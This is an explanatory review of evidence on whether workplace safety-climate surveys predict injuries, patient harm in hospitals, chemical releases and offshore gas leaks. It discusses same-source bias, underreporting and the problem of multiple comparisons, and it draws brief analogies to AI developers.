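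It is harder to assess whether safety climate predicts serious injuries. In studies that counted only injuries reportable under US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules, generally those needing more than first aid, the uncorrected correlation between climate and later injuries was only −0.08, compared with −0.24 in studies that also counted minor ones. But the −0.08 comes from two results and 50 groups, so climate may predict serious injuries just as well. Minor injuries are much easier to study. Zohar's survey of 53 work groups predicted "micro-accidents", which needed only basic first aid, five months after workers completed it. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, described this as the only earlier case in which a climate questionnaire had predicted actual safety performance.

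### Whether injuries lower the scores

Injuries can also lower climate scores, because a crew judges its managers partly by the accidents it has seen. In the pooled studies, the correlation between climate scores and earlier injuries was −0.29, compared with −0.24 for later injuries. Beus and colleagues describe the difference as very small.

Measuring climate first does not fully solve the problem. If last year's injuries lowered this year's climate scores, and groups with many injuries last year tend to have many next year, climate scores would predict next year's injuries even if climate itself had no effect on them.

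The size of this effect depends on how stable injury rates are. If, for illustration, groups' injury rates in successive periods correlate at 0.5, earlier injuries alone would produce a correlation of −0.29 × 0.5 = −0.145 between climate and later injuries. Holding earlier injuries constant would then reduce the −0.24 to about −0.11, which would account for about 1 per cent of the variation in later injuries. Earlier injuries could explain the whole −0.24 only if the rates correlated at 0.83, which is unlikely for small groups whose injuries depend heavily on chance.

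A lasting hazard is a more serious rival explanation. A crew that works at height may have more injuries every year and also give its employer lower scores, especially if the survey contains stray questions about how dangerous the job is. Climate scores would then correlate about equally with earlier and later injuries, which is roughly what Beus and colleagues found. The problem is worst when researchers compare companies in different industries. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2006) examined insurance claims at 33 companies because earlier researchers had rarely allowed for differences in hazard between industries.

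Two of the pooled results count somewhat against both rival explanations. If a constant hazard produced the correlation, counting injuries over a longer period should measure the hazard better and strengthen the correlation, but the correlation was weaker over longer periods. Management commitment also correlated more strongly with later injuries (−0.30) than with earlier ones (−0.22), although the two figures come from different sets of studies. A researcher could test these explanations more directly by measuring injuries before and after the survey and checking whether climate predicts later injuries among groups with similar earlier records.

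### Construction sites and the newest studies

Researchers developed NOSACQ-50 and the S-CAT in construction, but much of the injury evidence there is retrospective. S-CAT scores were associated with companies' most recent injury rates. In 26 Colombian construction companies, NOSACQ-50 scores from workers, supervisors and site managers were not significantly correlated with the company's injury rate over three years. But with only 26 companies, a correlation must reach about ±0.39 to be statistically significant, so the Colombian study would probably have missed a true correlation of −0.24. *Safety Culture and Safety Climate* (2019), an annotated bibliography, includes a 2011 study of construction workers by Abbe and colleagues in which climate was associated with both self-reported injuries and injuries in OSHA logs.

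Recent studies of other physical work have larger samples or cover countries that researchers had neglected. For *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries*, Shabani, Moen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 321 production workers at four sites in Tanzania and found that 65 per cent had been injured in the past year. Among workers who gave management's priority and ability in safety a low score, 80 per cent had been injured, compared with 27 per cent of those who gave it a good score. This difference is much larger than the pooled correlations would suggest.

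The Tanzanian study also shows why the direction of causation matters. Only two of the seven NOSACQ-50 dimensions predicted injury after Shabani and colleagues adjusted for experience and working hours. One was management's safety priority and ability, and the other was how fairly management treats people after an accident. Injured workers know from experience how management treated them, so if it blamed them, the injury caused the low fairness score.

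Min, Jang and colleagues (2024) asked 5,512 employees in a Korean online panel five questions based on NOSACQ-50 (*Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*). Employees who described a poor climate had 2.20 times the odds of injury, after adjustment for income, working hours and other factors. Odds are the number of people injured divided by the number not injured, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Employees who said that management did not encourage them to follow safety rules when the schedule was tight had about twice the odds of injury.

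Doubled odds of injury can go with a very small correlation between safety climate and injury. Only 77 of the Korean employees had been injured, about 2 per cent of those with a poor climate and 1 per cent of the rest. The correlation is about −0.04 because nearly everyone was uninjured whatever the climate. The odds ratio is more useful for comparing risks, but the correlation better shows how little the survey helps to predict who will be hurt.

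*An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had the largest samples of the new studies. Its first survey covered 22,719 people in 275 US fire departments in 2017–2018, and its second covered another 16,882 in 170 departments in 2019–2020. Each department's climate scores were averages of its respondents' answers, on a 100-point scale. In the first survey, each extra point for management commitment was associated with 2 per cent lower odds that a firefighter had been injured in the past year, and each extra point for supervisors' support with 5 per cent lower odds. For a ten-point difference, the odds were about 18 and 40 per cent lower, respectively.

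The second survey gave weaker support. Geczik and colleagues highlight only one link with injuries from it, in volunteer departments, where just 34 people reported an injury. The departments also chose to take part, and those most worried about safety may have been the most likely to join.

Shabani, Min, Geczik and their colleagues all asked about injuries in the previous twelve months, so none of them measured safety climate before the injuries happened. Their studies strengthen the evidence that climate and injuries are related in many countries and occupations, but they add almost nothing to the evidence that a survey can predict injuries. The evidence for prediction still depends heavily on the 11 results that Beus and colleagues pooled in 2010.

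### When the same person reports climate and injuries

In most of these recent studies, workers reported both the safety climate and their own injuries, often on the same form. This produces same-source bias, a correlation that comes from the person answering rather than from the workplace.

When workers report both safety climate and their own injuries, how they feel about work can make the two appear related. For example, two workers on the same crew may have the same foreman and the same bruised hand. The one who is unhappy at work rates the foreman poorly and remembers to report the bruise, while the one who is content rates the foreman highly and forgets it. A researcher comparing their forms would find that poor climate goes with injury, although both men had the same climate and the same injury.

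Same-source bias normally makes the relationship between climate and injuries look stronger than it is, and even a modest bias would matter. Suppose that a gloomy outlook correlates at −0.4 with climate scores and at 0.3 with reported injuries. That alone would produce a correlation of −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12 between climate and injuries, which is close to the pooled correlations of −0.14 and −0.16 for individual workers.

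Averaging responses within each fire department reduces the bias from respondents' moods. The departments had about 80 respondents each, so one firefighter's mood had little effect on the department's climate score. Some bias remains, because a bad year can lower morale across a whole department and make everyone more likely to remember their injuries.

A better remedy is to have someone else measure the outcome. Cooper and Phillips did this at a packaging plant with 540 employees, where 48 trained workers observed how safely their colleagues worked for 10 to 20 minutes a day. Employees' views on the importance of safety training, one of seven climate scales, predicted the safe behaviour observed. An earlier study of road construction by Glendon and Litherland found no direct relationship between climate and observed behaviour, but its observers watched only in five-minute periods over a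 single day.

Cooper and Phillips also repeated the climate survey a year later. Changes in climate scores correlated with changes in behaviour at 0.56, which was not statistically significant. A correlation that large misses significance only in samples of about a dozen or fewer, so the result leaves open whether behaviour improves when climate does.

### Injuries missing from the records

Company records avoid same-source bias, but they omit many injuries. Washington State University's *Accident under-reporting and safety climate* explains that workers may not report an injury to their employer, and employers may not report it to the authorities. During the construction of Denver International Airport, which involved 433 companies, the injury rate based on compensation claims was twice the official rate for the industry and area, according to Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013) in *Construction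 Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*.

Moore and colleagues asked American plumbers and pipe workers whether they had ever failed to report an injury, and why. Of the 135 who answered, 36 (27 per cent) had. Most of the 36 said the injury was small, and nearly half said pain was part of the job. A quarter feared that no contractor would hire them again if they filed a claim, and five wanted to keep a bonus for having no lost work time. The 27 per cent is a rough figure because only 22 per cent of the workers who received the questionnaire returned it. The reasons still show how underreporting can depend on climate, since workers who expect to be punished for reporting an injury have a motive to hide it.

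In 2008 Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University, and two colleagues tested whether safety climate affects injury reporting. They studied the construction of a large semiconductor factory, with about 2,400 workers and 37 contractors, according to Moore and colleagues. Because the factory's owner had arranged insurance for the whole project, Probst's team could compare the injuries in each contractor's official log with those reported to the insurance programme. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* reports that contractors with a poor safety climate had failed to record 81 per cent of eligible injuries, compared with 47 per cent for those with a good one. The true shares may be higher, because injuries that workers hid from everyone would be missing from both sources.

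These percentages are large enough to reverse a comparison between contractors. If a contractor with a poor climate had 100 eligible injuries and one of the same size with a good climate had 60, the first would log 19 and the second 32. The logs would make the safer contractor look more dangerous. The two logs would match only if the contractor with the poor climate had about 2.8 times as many eligible injuries as the other.

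Underreporting of this kind pushes the correlation between climate and recorded injuries towards zero, or even makes it positive. Where researchers used company logs, the real relationship may therefore be stronger than they found. Recorded injuries may also rise when a company improves its safety climate, because workers stop hiding them. An AI developer that ranked its teams by the number of incidents they logged would have the same problem.

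The bias can also strengthen the negative correlation between climate scores and recorded injuries. Workers who are afraid to report an injury may be afraid to criticise their managers in a survey, so their company would have high climate scores and few recorded injuries regardless of how safe it is.

Reporting depends on more than climate. *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations and found that supervisors' enforcement of safety predicted underreporting more consistently than organisational climate did. The systematic review *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* concludes that underreporting is common, particularly among low-paid workers from ethnic minorities and in poor psychosocial work environments, but that estimates of its extent depend on how researchers measure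 it.

Christian and colleagues found that safety climate correlated more strongly with injuries in official records than with injuries that workers reported in surveys, the opposite of what we would expect if same-source bias and underreporting were the main distortions. Group climate had a correlation of −0.42 with injuries in medical or OSHA records and −0.21 with self-reported injuries. For individuals, the correlations were −0.20 and −0.13. They concluded that same-source bias may not be a major concern in safety research. This is reassuring but far from decisive, because the −0.21 comes from only two results and 63 groups, and the studies that used records differed from the others in other ways besides their source of injury data. Workers may also misremember their injuries, which would weaken the self-reported correlations and could hide a bias that inflates them.

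## Hospital studies that compare survey scores with patient harm

In hospital studies, doctors and nurses answer the survey and patients suffer the harm, whereas in most of the injury studies the workers who answered were the ones who might get hurt. Hospitals are the closest precedent for AI developers in this respect, because both employ skilled professionals whose mistakes mostly hurt other people. Hospital staff also face workplace hazards, but researchers treat these as a separate subject, as in *Associations between patient safety culture and workplace safety culture in hospital settings* (2024).

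Harm is harder to count when it falls on someone other than the worker. A roofer knows when he has been hurt in a fall, but a surgeon may never hear that a patient developed an infection after going home. Researchers have to look for the harm, and the number they find depends on where they look. Hospital researchers call harm caused by care rather than by illness an adverse event. Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023) report in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* that at least 10 per cent of hospital patients suffer one, and that about half of these events are preventable. Researchers therefore have far more events to analyse in hospitals than on a building site.

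### What the reviews found

Hospitals survey their staff because they presume that scores are related to patient outcomes. *How Safety Culture Surveys Influence the Quality and Safety of Healthcare Organisations* (2023) acknowledges that some studies support this and others do not. Vikan and colleagues searched seven databases in January 2022, screened 1,743 articles and found 34 studies that compared survey scores with adverse events. Better scores were associated with fewer adverse events in 26 of the studies (76 per cent), and the other eight found no association.

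The review has no separate category for studies that linked better survey scores to worse patient safety, but two of the 26 studies had some results of this kind. In 37 American hospital units, stronger management support was associated with more reported falls. In nursing homes for US veterans, higher overall ratings from nurses were associated with more catheter use.

The figure of 76 per cent (26 of 34 studies) overstates the strength of the evidence. Vikan and colleagues counted a study as supportive if better scores, overall or on only some dimensions of the survey, went with lower rates of all or only some adverse events. With the 12 dimensions of the original Hospital Survey, a study of six kinds of event can make 72 comparisons. By chance alone, three or four should be statistically significant, and about half of those should link better scores with less harm. One of the 26 studies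 covered 44 neonatal intensive care units in California and found that better scores went with improvement on one of nine measures, the infection rate. Another of the 26 used the same survey of the same 2,073 staff, so the 34 studies are not fully independent.

Counting studies also gives a study of seven hospitals the same weight as one of 600. An earlier meta-analysis by Groves pooled ten studies and found no significant association. Vikan and colleagues judged the newer studies too different from one another to pool, so their review has no pooled figure to compare with the −0.24 that Beus and colleagues calculated for injuries.

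Vikan and colleagues rated 24 of the studies fair, seven good and three poor. Five of the seven good studies found an association, as did all three poor ones, so the association is not limited to poor research. Low response rates do not explain the disagreement between studies either. Vikan and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 60 per cent, and about 62 per cent of the studies either missed it or gave no response rate, both among those that found an association and among those that did not. About a third of the studies had small samples, averaging fewer than 20 respondents per unit or hospital. Because Vikan and colleagues included only peer-reviewed articles, they may have missed unpublished studies that found no association.

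Nearly half of the studies measured climate and harm over the same period. Only five measured all the harm after the survey, as a test of predictive validity requires. All five found some association, and the largest covered 18,223 staff in 91 American hospitals. But one of the five is the study in which management support was associated with more falls, and another drew its data on harm from a single hospital's incident reports.

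Some of the studies also suggest that scores from frontline nurses and physicians are more closely related to harm than managers' scores. A company-wide average that includes many managers could therefore be less informative than the answers of the people doing the work.

### Large studies of infections and deaths

The strongest correlations come from small studies. In seven Minnesota hospitals, scores for teamwork between units had a correlation of −0.96 with infections after colon surgery. With only seven hospitals, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 to be statistically significant, so any significant result from a study this small will look strong.

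Four of the 34 studies covered more than 90 hospitals, and their results are mixed. Two found fewer complications in hospitals with better scores. A third, of heart attack patients in 171 hospitals, found no association between scores and deaths within 30 days. The fourth compared survey responses from 27,009 nurses with deaths in 600 hospitals. Hospitals with better scores had fewer deaths, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for the nurses' work environment, which includes staffing.

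Meddings, Reichert and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the association between Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture (HSOPS)*, used data from two national American programmes to prevent infections from catheters, which are tubes placed in a vein or the bladder. They analysed 598 hospital units in the programme on bloodstream infections and 675 in the programme on urinary infections. Staff took the Hospital Survey at the start and again about a year later, and each unit recorded its infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. Infections fell by 47 per cent in the first programme and 23 per cent in the second, but neither the starting scores nor the later ones were significantly associated with infection rates. In the intensive care units of the bloodstream programme, the share of positive answers about overall safety fell from 60 to 56 per cent.

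Meddings and colleagues offer two explanations. Hospitals may be able to prevent these infections by standardising how staff insert, maintain and remove catheters, without any change in climate. Alternatively, the climate may have improved in ways the survey did not detect. The first explanation is less likely to apply to an AI developer, which has few hazards as well understood as catheter infections.

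Only 24 per cent of units in the bloodstream programme and 43 per cent in the urinary programme supplied any survey results. This is a serious gap in the study's data because those units may not be typical. The researchers also used a strict significance threshold of 1 per cent because they were running many tests, so they could have missed a weak association. But a strong association should have been visible with more than a thousand units across the two programmes.

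A more recent Swiss study is slightly more favourable. Pfeiffer, Atkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Are cross-sectional safety climate survey results in operating room staff associated with…*, surveyed 2,769 operating-room staff in 54 hospitals. They compared the scores with infection rates after hip and knee replacements (41 hospitals), bowel surgery (28) and caesarean sections (11). Hospitals with better scores tended to have fewer infections after all three, but the association was significant only for hip and knee replacements, which had the most hospitals to compare.

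The one significant result provides weak support. Pfeiffer and colleagues tested safety climate and teamwork for each type of operation. If six such tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time. They also compared infections from 2017 to 2019 with a 2019 survey, so most of the infections preceded the survey and the score was largely a lagging indicator.

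### How the method of counting changes the answer

Hospital researchers have five main ways to count harm, and each misses different events.

| Method | How an event enters the count | What can distort the count |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' recollection | Nurses estimate how often each kind of event happened in the past year | Memory and mood, especially when the same nurses rate the climate |
| Voluntary incident reports | Staff tell the hospital about an event | Willingness to report |
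| Billing codes | Software searches discharge records for codes that suggest a complication | Events that nobody coded |
| Infection and mortality records | Hospitals track deaths, or infections that meet a fixed definition | How thoroughly hospitals follow up, and how ill the patients were |
| Chart audits | Trained reviewers read a sample of patients' records | What staff wrote down, and differences between reviewers |

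The standard chart audit is the Global Trigger Tool. Reviewers first scan each record for "triggers", clues that something may have gone wrong, and then read the flagged records more closely. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Whittington and colleagues (2011) compared this audit with billing-code indicators and voluntary reports for the same patients in three leading American hospitals. The sample was 795 records, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. Of 393 adverse events, the audit found 354, the billing-code indicators 35 and voluntary reports four, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds*.

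Voluntary reports miss most adverse events, and many of them concern something else. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported by patients*, a 2011 Dutch study, found that staff had reported only 2 per cent of the adverse events in patients' records. In its sample, 441 patients had an adverse event and 348 were the subject of an incident report, complaint or claim, but only 16 were in both groups. Most of the reports, complaints and claims therefore concerned something that the reviewers of the records had not classed as an adverse event.

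Hospitals still miss much of the harm to patients even when they use more than voluntary reports. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Its *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) estimated that 25 per cent of hospitalised Medicare patients were harmed that month. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured the events it had found, and published the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals had definitely captured 94 of 266 events and missed 49 per cent, with the rest unclear. Staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm.

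That last figure matters for climate research because a ward's safety climate partly determines what its staff count as harm. Staff who regard bedsores as inevitable will report few of them, and may also rate their ward's safety highly.

Relying on nurses' recollection can instead create an association where none exists. In *The relationship between patient safety culture and adverse events in Iranian hospitals*, Moosavi, Amerzadeh and colleagues (2023) asked 360 nurses to complete the Hospital Survey and recall how often six kinds of event had happened. Seven of the 72 possible links were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce three or four, and none of the seven involved wound infections. In *The relationship between patient safety culture and patient safety competency with adverse events*, Hafezi, Babaii and colleagues (2022) used a similar method with 338 nurses. For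 some dimensions, each extra point was associated with about 24 to 34 per cent lower odds that a nurse recalled a given kind of event. Same-source bias could explain part of these links, because the same nurses supplied both sets of answers.

In the 2023 review, survey scores had some association with harm in 12 of 13 studies that used registers, a category that combines billing codes, clinical databases and incident systems. The same was true in six of seven studies that used nurses' recollection and four of six in which staff recorded events during the study. Only four of the eight chart reviews found an association, which suggests that the association may weaken when researchers search more thoroughly for harm.

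But that pattern depends on how Vikan and colleagues classified the studies. Two of the chart reviews that found no association used AHRQ's quality indicators, which other studies in the review took from registers. A third used the data-collection rules of a national surgical programme whose database Vikan and colleagues classified elsewhere as a register. If these three are counted as register studies, four of five chart reviews and 12 of 16 register studies found an association, so chart reviews no longer appear less likely to find one.

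Comparisons within a single study are more informative because the hospitals and the survey stay the same. In 49 American hospitals, better scores were associated with fewer complications after surgery, but not significantly with deaths or readmissions. Deaths are the hardest outcome to hide, but they are rare and many have little to do with the quality of care, so death rates could easily fail to reflect a real effect of climate on safety.

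### Two departments in Norway

Farup (2015), in *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?*, compared two medical departments in separate hospitals of the same Norwegian trust. Staff completed the Hospital Survey in 2008 and 2009. One trained team later used the Global Trigger Tool to audit patients' records from the same period. The study used 185 completed surveys and 272 records.

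| | Department 1 | Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who answered | 142 of 245 (58%) | 43 of 52 (83%) |
| Average unit score, out of 5 | 3.62 | 3.90 |
| Staff's own safety grade, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.79 |
| Records with an adverse event | 10 of 135 (7%) | 28 of 137 (20%) |
| Records with only mild, temporary harm | 5 | 21 |
| Records with more serious harm | 5 | 7 |

Department 1 had a lower survey score than department 2 but fewer adverse events in the chart audit. Its staff also said they reported more events each year. A manager who looked only at the survey and the number of reports would have judged department 2 safer.

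Differences between the patients do not readily explain the result. In department 1, 73 per cent of patients had cancer, compared with 13 per cent in department 2, and the average stay was longer (6.8 days against 4.7). Patients who stay longer have more time to be harmed, so the gap widens when harm is counted per day of care, to about 11 harmed patients per 1,000 days in department 1 and 43 in department 2. After adjusting for age, sex, length of stay, cancer and other factors, Farup found that patients in department 2 had 3.64 times the odds of an adverse event. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 1.30 to 10.24.

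Farup suggests several reasons why the survey and the audit disagreed. Staff with critical views may have been more likely to answer in department 1, where many did not respond. Staff in department 2 may have unconsciously given the "correct" answers, or not known enough about their own failings to judge their work accurately. Department 2 may also have been better at recording minor problems, and the audit covers only what staff record. The figures fit this last explanation best, because nearly all the difference was in the mildest category of harm. Each department had three records in the most severe category, death.

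The audit is also an imperfect measure of harm. AHRQ PSNet says that reviewers who use the Global Trigger Tool have excellent agreement, but Farup cites research in which two teams agreed on only 31 per cent of the events. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) also notes that reported rates of harm vary widely. One team audited both departments, which removed differences between teams, but that team could still have made mistakes.

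Even with perfect measurements, two departments could not show how climate and harm are related. The difference in harm has a p-value of 0.003, which means that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large between two samples of records. This does not show that climate contributed to the gap, because only two departments were compared and any two points lie on a straight line. Any other difference between the departments, such as in equipment or record-keeping, could explain the gap equally well.

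Farup's result is not very surprising, because if climate and harm had the same correlation as in the pooled injury studies, −0.24, roughly 42 pairs in 100 would still show more harm where the score was better. A study that used the same survey and the same kind of audit in eight units of two Palestinian hospitals found the opposite, with better scores going with fewer adverse events.

Farup's study shows that a hospital cannot assume its higher-scoring department is the safer one. Farup goes further and argues that nobody should use these surveys as a stand-in for safety until researchers have better tested them against actual harm. Farup compared only two departments, which is weak evidence for that advice, but the large study by Meddings and colleagues also supports it.

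### Why reports can rise when harm falls

As with injury logs on construction sites, a better climate can increase the number of reported events while reducing actual harm. The number of reports is a product of two things:

reported events = actual events × share reported

When staff report only a small share of events, a small change in that share has a large effect on the number of reports. If a better climate raises the share from 2 to 4 per cent, the number of reports falls only if actual harm falls by more than half. A hospital that treated a rise in reports as a sign of danger would penalise the ward for reporting more honestly.

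This is one reason event reports are a poor test of a climate survey. The Hospital Survey includes a question about how many events staff have reported, but *Patient safety in surgical environments*, a Norwegian study of the survey, cites evidence that the answer is probably not useful as an outcome measure.

Near misses are also hard to interpret. A study of 9,821 patient charts from 62 American emergency departments was one of the eight in the 2023 review that found no association. The scores had no association with preventable harm, but departments with better scores had 1.79 times the rate of intercepted near misses, which are errors that someone caught before they reached the patient. Staff in the higher-scoring departments may have caught more errors or been more careful to record the ones they caught.

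To try to separate harm from how thoroughly hospitals record it, researchers can use outcomes with fixed definitions, such as infections, and measure how carefully each hospital looks for them. External auditors in Switzerland score hospitals from 0 to 50 on how thoroughly they track infections after surgery. According to Pfeiffer and colleagues, hospitals with higher scores report more infections after certain operations, probably because they find more of them. A researcher can then compare hospitals with similar scores.

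Another approach is to compare mild and serious events. If a department differs only in being better at recording, it should have many more mild events than other departments but about the same number of serious ones, as in Norway. This comparison works only if hospitals reliably record serious harm, but HHS OIG found that they were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

The most direct method is to find harm through an independent audit and then check how much of it the hospital's own reporting system captured, as HHS OIG did. Researchers can then compare each hospital's climate scores with the amount of harm and the share captured. If a better climate both reduces harm and improves reporting, hospitals with higher scores should have less harm in the audit and capture a larger share of it. The audit has to use evidence that staff do not control, such as laboratory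 results, because reviewers who read only the staff's notes will find more harm on the wards that keep the best notes.

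## Petrochemical plants and offshore rigs: surveys against leaks, fires and disasters

Disasters at refineries and on oil rigs are so rare that researchers can hardly ever compare them with climate scores. Some researchers instead use the smaller spills, fires and gas leaks that occur every year. Others study a single disaster and compare what investigators found with what workers had said in a survey.

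### Spills and fires at 62 chemical sites

The chemical manufacturer that Payne and colleagues studied invited about 16,000 employees to take an online survey in 2007, and about half answered. After matching the answers to incident records, the researchers had data on 7,728 employees at 62 sites. The company's safety staff wrote most of the survey's 12 statements, all of which were about process safety.

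The company sorted its incidents into environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage, and graded them by severity, from "learning events" and near misses up to Level 3. A Level 1 fire did less than $10,000 of damage, and Level 2 property damage cost between $10,000 and $150,000. Payne and colleagues compared each site's average answers with its incidents in the year before the survey and the year after. The table gives some of the correlations with later incidents.

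| Statement | Level 1 releases | Level 2 releases | Level 1 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site does routine housekeeping well | −0.28 | −0.42 | −0.44 |
| Health and safety problems are promptly corrected | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.34 |
| Systems prevent large backlogs | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Every incident is taken seriously and investigated | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Management focuses on process safety in audits | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
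| Operators may act, including shutting down, if a safety device fails | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

The statements about things workers can see did best. Payne and colleagues suspect the average worker may not know whether all the processing equipment is properly maintained, but can tell at a glance whether anyone looks after the site.

Answers to the statement about shutting equipment down were surprisingly weakly related to incidents, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.13 across all three kinds of incident, before and after the survey. Payne and colleagues suggest that workers at so many sites felt able to act that the answers varied too little to predict anything. But their own figures don't fit that explanation, because the site averages for this statement had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.6, as large as for any of the 12, while those for housekeeping had only 0.4. Perhaps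 few operators have ever needed to shut anything down, so their answers describe company policy rather than their experience. A question about whether staff may halt the launch of an AI model could have the same weakness.

A few sites probably account for much of the study's findings. Sites averaged 1.3 Level 2 releases in the year after the survey, but the standard deviation was 3.0, so most sites had few or none and a handful had many. Payne and colleagues also don't mention adjusting for site size. A big plant has more pipes that can leak and may be harder to keep tidy, which alone could produce a negative correlation between housekeeping and spills.

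### How many of the results could be chance

The environmental table correlates 12 statements with eight outcomes, which cover four grades of severity in each of two years. Seven of the 96 correlations were significant, when chance alone would produce about five. Four of the seven concern housekeeping, two concern correcting problems promptly, and one concerns preventing backlogs.

Whether seven is surprisingly many depends on how the tests are related. If they were independent, the number of false alarms, *X*, would follow a binomial distribution:

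P(X ≥ 7) = 1 − Σ C(96, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(96 − k), summed over k = 0 to 6

If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce seven or more false alarms in about one table out of five. But they are not independent. Workers who praise the housekeeping at their site are likely to praise the repairs too, and a site with many releases in one year will often have many in the next. The expected number of false alarms is still about five, but they tend to come in clusters, so a total of seven is even less remarkable.

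A stricter method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. For 96 tests the threshold falls to about 0.05 per cent, so a correlation across 62 sites must be stronger than about ±0.43 to be statistically significant. The correlation of −0.42 between housekeeping and Level 2 releases is slightly too weak.

The tables for fires and property damage bring the total to 288 correlations, of which 15 are significant. Chance would produce about 14. Of the 144 correlations with later incidents, which matter most for prediction, five are significant, and chance would produce about seven.

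However, the number of significant correlations alone understates the evidence for the survey. All 15 are negative, as the theory predicts, whereas by chance positive and negative ones would be equally likely. They are also concentrated in two statements, with nine on housekeeping and five on prompt correction. These two statements are probably related to incidents, and the other ten are probably either unrelated or too weakly related to detect with 62 sites. A researcher could check this by choosing the two statements in advance and testing them at a different company.

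Even then, tidiness might not prevent releases. Housekeeping scores had almost the same correlation with Level 1 releases in the year before the survey (−0.26) as in the year after (−0.28). As in the injury studies, a lasting difference between sites could explain both correlations.

### Gas leaks on Norwegian installations

The most useful minor incident to count offshore is a hydrocarbon leak, an escape of oil or gas that could catch fire. Røed, Vinnem and Nistov explain that the Norwegian industry uses the annual number of leaks as a precursor indicator because containing oil and gas is crucial to preventing major accidents.

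*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011), by Kongsvik and colleagues, used a survey of 2,188 people at one oil and gas company to compare 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse climate scores had more leaks in both the 12 months before the survey and the 12 months after it, so the score was both a lagging and a leading indicator. It explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did.

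This is stronger evidence than the chemical study. Kongsvik and colleagues used a single climate indicator and one kind of incident, so chance findings are less likely than among the chemical study's 288 correlations. The comparison with technical indicators also makes it less likely that the climate score just reflects the condition of the equipment, though that depends on how well the indicators measure that condition.

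With just 28 installations, the study could detect only a fairly strong relationship, because a simple correlation must be beyond about ±0.37 to be significant at that sample size. Since the scores were linked with earlier leaks, those leaks may have lowered the scores, as injuries can.

Larger leaks are also fairly rare. *Analysis of HC leaks in 2010* (Vinnem and Røed, 2012) reports an average of 14 a year on Norwegian offshore installations between 2008 and 2011. Even if all 14 had occurred on the 28 installations in the climate study, at least half of the 28 would have had none that year. Researchers can get more events by including smaller leaks, but these are a less certain sign of an approaching explosion.

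### Why researchers cannot simply count disasters

Even the Level 3 incidents that were too rare for Payne and colleagues to analyse could be far smaller than a disaster like Texas City. A rough calculation shows how much data a direct test would need. Suppose that a disaster strikes one in 1,000 sites with a good climate each year and two in 1,000 sites with a poor one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold, a researcher would need roughly this many years of operation in each group:

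n = 7.84 × (0.001 + 0.002) ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

A year of operation here means one site running for one year, and 7.84 is a constant set by the 80 per cent and the significance threshold. A company with 62 sites, half in each group, would need about 760 years.

Warnings are also hard to act on because disasters are rare. In this example, a poor climate doubles the risk, yet 998 out of every 1,000 sites with a poor climate have no disaster in a given year, so a manager who ignored the survey would nearly always appear to have been right.

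Individual accidents are therefore likely to be the only evidence about surveys and disasters for some time. Three are especially useful because workers at the same site or company answered questions about safety shortly before or after the accident.

### BP's refineries after Texas City

On the day of the Texas City explosion, contract workers had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their safety record, according to Insurance Journal (2012). That record covered personal injuries, which BP had used to judge process safety. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that most causes of large accidents are unrelated to what occupational safety programmes try to prevent.

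The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker, wanted to know what the workforce thought about process safety specifically. It found no suitable questionnaire, so it wrote one. The 65 statements covered reporting problems, management's commitment, supervisors, procedures and equipment, workers' professionalism, and training. Of the 10,298 employees and contractors at BP's five US refineries, 7,451 completed it in May 2006, 14 months after the explosion.

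A survey taken after the explosion cannot show whether one taken before it would have given warning. By then the workers knew about the accident, and BP had announced extra money and staff for safety. The panel had no earlier results, or results from other companies, to compare with, so it set its own standard. It thought that 60 per cent positive answers, which might look good in an ordinary staff survey, was too lenient a standard where a failure could be catastrophic. It wanted BP's managers to pay particular attention wherever more than 25 per cent of answers were negative.

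Many groups exceeded that limit. The table shows the percentage who agreed that workers sometimes work around process safety concerns rather than report them.

| Group | Toledo | Whiting | Carson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 44 | 45 | 29 |
| Maintenance and craft technicians | 63* | 39 | 34 |
| Engineers | 44 | 32 | 39 |
| Health, safety, security and environment staff | 47* | 41 | 24 |
| Operations managers | 23 | 32 | 32 |
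| Contractors | 31 | 29 | 38 |

*Fewer than 25 people answered.

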